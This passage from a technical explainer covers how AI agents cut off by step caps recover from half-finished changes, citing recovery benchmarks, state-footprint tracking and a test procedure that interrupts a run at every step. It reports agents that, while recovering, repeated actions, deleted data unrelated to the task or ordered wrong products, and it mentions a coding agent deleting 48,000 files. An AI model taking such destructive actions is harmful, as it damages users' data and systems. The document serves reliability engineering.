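The framework has to enforce the rule, because an agent that can see its remaining steps may still start a sequence too late. The framework also needs a way to detect that stopping the service begins a sequence, such as requiring the agent to declare the sequence first. The rule doesn't help if the run crashes or someone presses Ctrl+C. It also fails if the estimate is too low, for example when an unexpected database error turns a three-step change into ten steps of repairs.

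For a routine update like this one, the single tool is the best choice, with a saved clean-up instruction in case the process dies. The reserve rule is more useful for sequences the agent works out for itself, because the developer can't turn those into a tool beforehand.

### How well agents recover from half-finished changes

Agents are poor at repairing a change that an interruption has left half made. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, October 2026) interrupted a simulated cloud deployment, database change, file upload and Git operation at different points. It tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 with four recovery methods. The table covers only trials in which the agent also completed the same task without a fault.

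| Method | Recovered: fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change, before confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Try again with an idempotency key | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Keep a local log and try again | 76.7% | 0% | 45.6% |
| Check, then try again | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

Every successful recovery from a half-made change came from the cloud task, where a check could confirm that the new version was already in place. In the Git task, the interrupted command left a lock file, which Git uses to prevent two programs from making changes at once, and Git could not continue while the file was there. In the upload task, the check couldn't detect the parts that had already arrived, so the agent sent them again. A recovery tool therefore has to show the half-made state and offer a safe way to repair it, such as removing a lock file after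 confirming that no process still uses it.

Idempotency keys did little in these tests partly because many of the simulated services ignored them. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 tasks in a larger test support keys, recovery from a lost confirmation rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, with no duplicates. But keys only protect single requests and can't restore a sequence that stopped between two requests.

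Those faults were artificial, but Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied failures that agents caused themselves in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications. The agents wrote blocks of code that made several changes at once. Sometimes a block failed after making some of the changes, and the agent rewrote the code and carried on. In a sample of these cases, 30 of 143 recoveries did harm that remained when the run ended. Trofimov and Novikov estimate a rate of 24.6% after adjusting for how they chose the sample, with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 34.4%.

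Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries repeated an earlier action. Four deleted data unrelated to the task, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Some of those new mistakes might have happened even without the earlier failure. Nearly all the confirmed cases involved a shopping application, and one small model, gpt-oss-20b, accounted for more than half of them, so the rate may be quite different for current models and other work.

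If the framework had used a log of past calls to block every call that matched an earlier successful one, it could have stopped all the harmful changes in only 14 to 18 of the 30 recoveries. It would also have blocked changes that the task required in 30 of the sampled cases. For example, an agent that clears a cart after a rejected order has to add the same product again. In a small trial with 17 cases, letting the model choose the identifiers for its actions didn't detectably help, because the model gave the same action a new identifier when it rewrote the code. This trial is a stronger reason for the framework to manage the identifiers than Li's results, where strong models usually attached and reused them correctly.

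A separate planning program can help a model choose the next recovery step. In another October 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues gave two small open models half-finished tasks on simulated services. The models safely completed 30 of 58 with the planner's advice, and 9 with only the evidence and instructions. In both cases, another program blocked unsafe actions before they ran.

The planner had a list of every way each service might behave, which a developer wouldn't have for a real bank or email provider. The planning may also not have been essential. In a separate test without language models, fixed rules safely completed 28 of 37 cases, the same number as the planner. The rules, which a developer can write without a complex planner, included checking the service, waiting for late effects, retrying with a valid key, continuing with unrelated work, compensating and asking a person.

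### Keeping track of what a run has changed

To clean up after a cut-off, the framework needs a list of everything the run touched. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, call the set of things an agent reads and writes its footprint. They distinguish three kinds of state:

| Where the state is | Can it be restored? | Can it be produced again? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's conversation and private files | yes, from a snapshot | the files can, but the model's reasoning may differ |
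| The framework's plans and task records | yes | yes, from a log |
| Outside databases, code repositories and services | only if the system holds changes back; otherwise by compensation | only if the action is safe to repeat |

One proposal is to give each task an identifier and attach it to every change the task makes in any system. After a cut-off, the framework could find all the changes with that identifier, restore a snapshot where one exists, and use compensating actions elsewhere. It could also identify which other agents had read the affected data and might need to redo their work.

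The paper, released in October 2026 ahead of its publication date, doesn't test this kind of recovery. Its experiments had several agents work on the same code. In one task, agents running in parallel without tracking their shared data overwrote files and used outdated code. A new plan that ran the conflicting tasks in order fixed this and was still 1.23 times as fast as running every task in sequence. This result supports tracking shared data, but it doesn't support the claim that footprints would make it safe to cut off a run.

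Developers can already use a simple version of this idea by having the agent's tools write the run's identifier into each database row, file name and payment description. A search for "run 1842" will then find most of what that run left behind, but not deletions, which need their own log entries.

### Evidence from real incidents

There appears to be no well-documented public case of lasting damage caused by a step cap or budget cutting off an agent. Reports of real damage usually concern agents that were still acting, as in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* (junctions are links between folders). A tighter step cap might have limited that kind of harm.

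Damage from a cut-off run may also go unrecognised, since a company that finds a service switched off might record an ordinary outage without tracing it to an agent's step limit. For now, the case for precautions is based on simulations, Joshi's tests and the general behaviour of interrupted programs. A developer can get better evidence about a particular agent by deliberately interrupting its runs.

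### Testing by cutting the run at every step

The test needs disposable copies of the files, databases and services the agent uses. The developer first records one complete run of *N* steps, then repeats it with every possible cap:

```
for k in 1 to N:
    reset the test systems
    replay the recorded run with step_cap = k
    wait for late effects and clean-up
    inspect the outside systems
    resume the run, let it finish and inspect again
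```

Replaying the model's recorded replies ensures that each test interrupts the same run, and it uses no tokens. The resumed part should use the real model, at least for a sample of interruptions, to find out whether the agent repeats an action or misjudges what work remains.

The developer should write down the acceptable states before starting. In the service example, the service must be running, the database must be fully at the old or new version, and there must be no leftover processes or lock files. Without a fix, the test would fail at caps of 50 and 51 but pass at 49 and 52, so testing only one or two caps could easily miss the problem.

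The inspection should include the history of outside actions as well as the final state. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, the final balance is correct, but Li's benchmark still counts a duplicate because the customer was charged twice.

Step caps stop a run only between steps, so the developer also needs to test interruptions during individual tool calls. Joshi recommends killing the program before, during and after a call, and again when two of three results have arrived. The developer should also test the same calls with Ctrl+C and with a tool timeout. After each interruption, the developer should wait longer than the command would normally take and then check for its side effect, because checking as soon as Crewroom reported "aborted" would have found nothing wrong.
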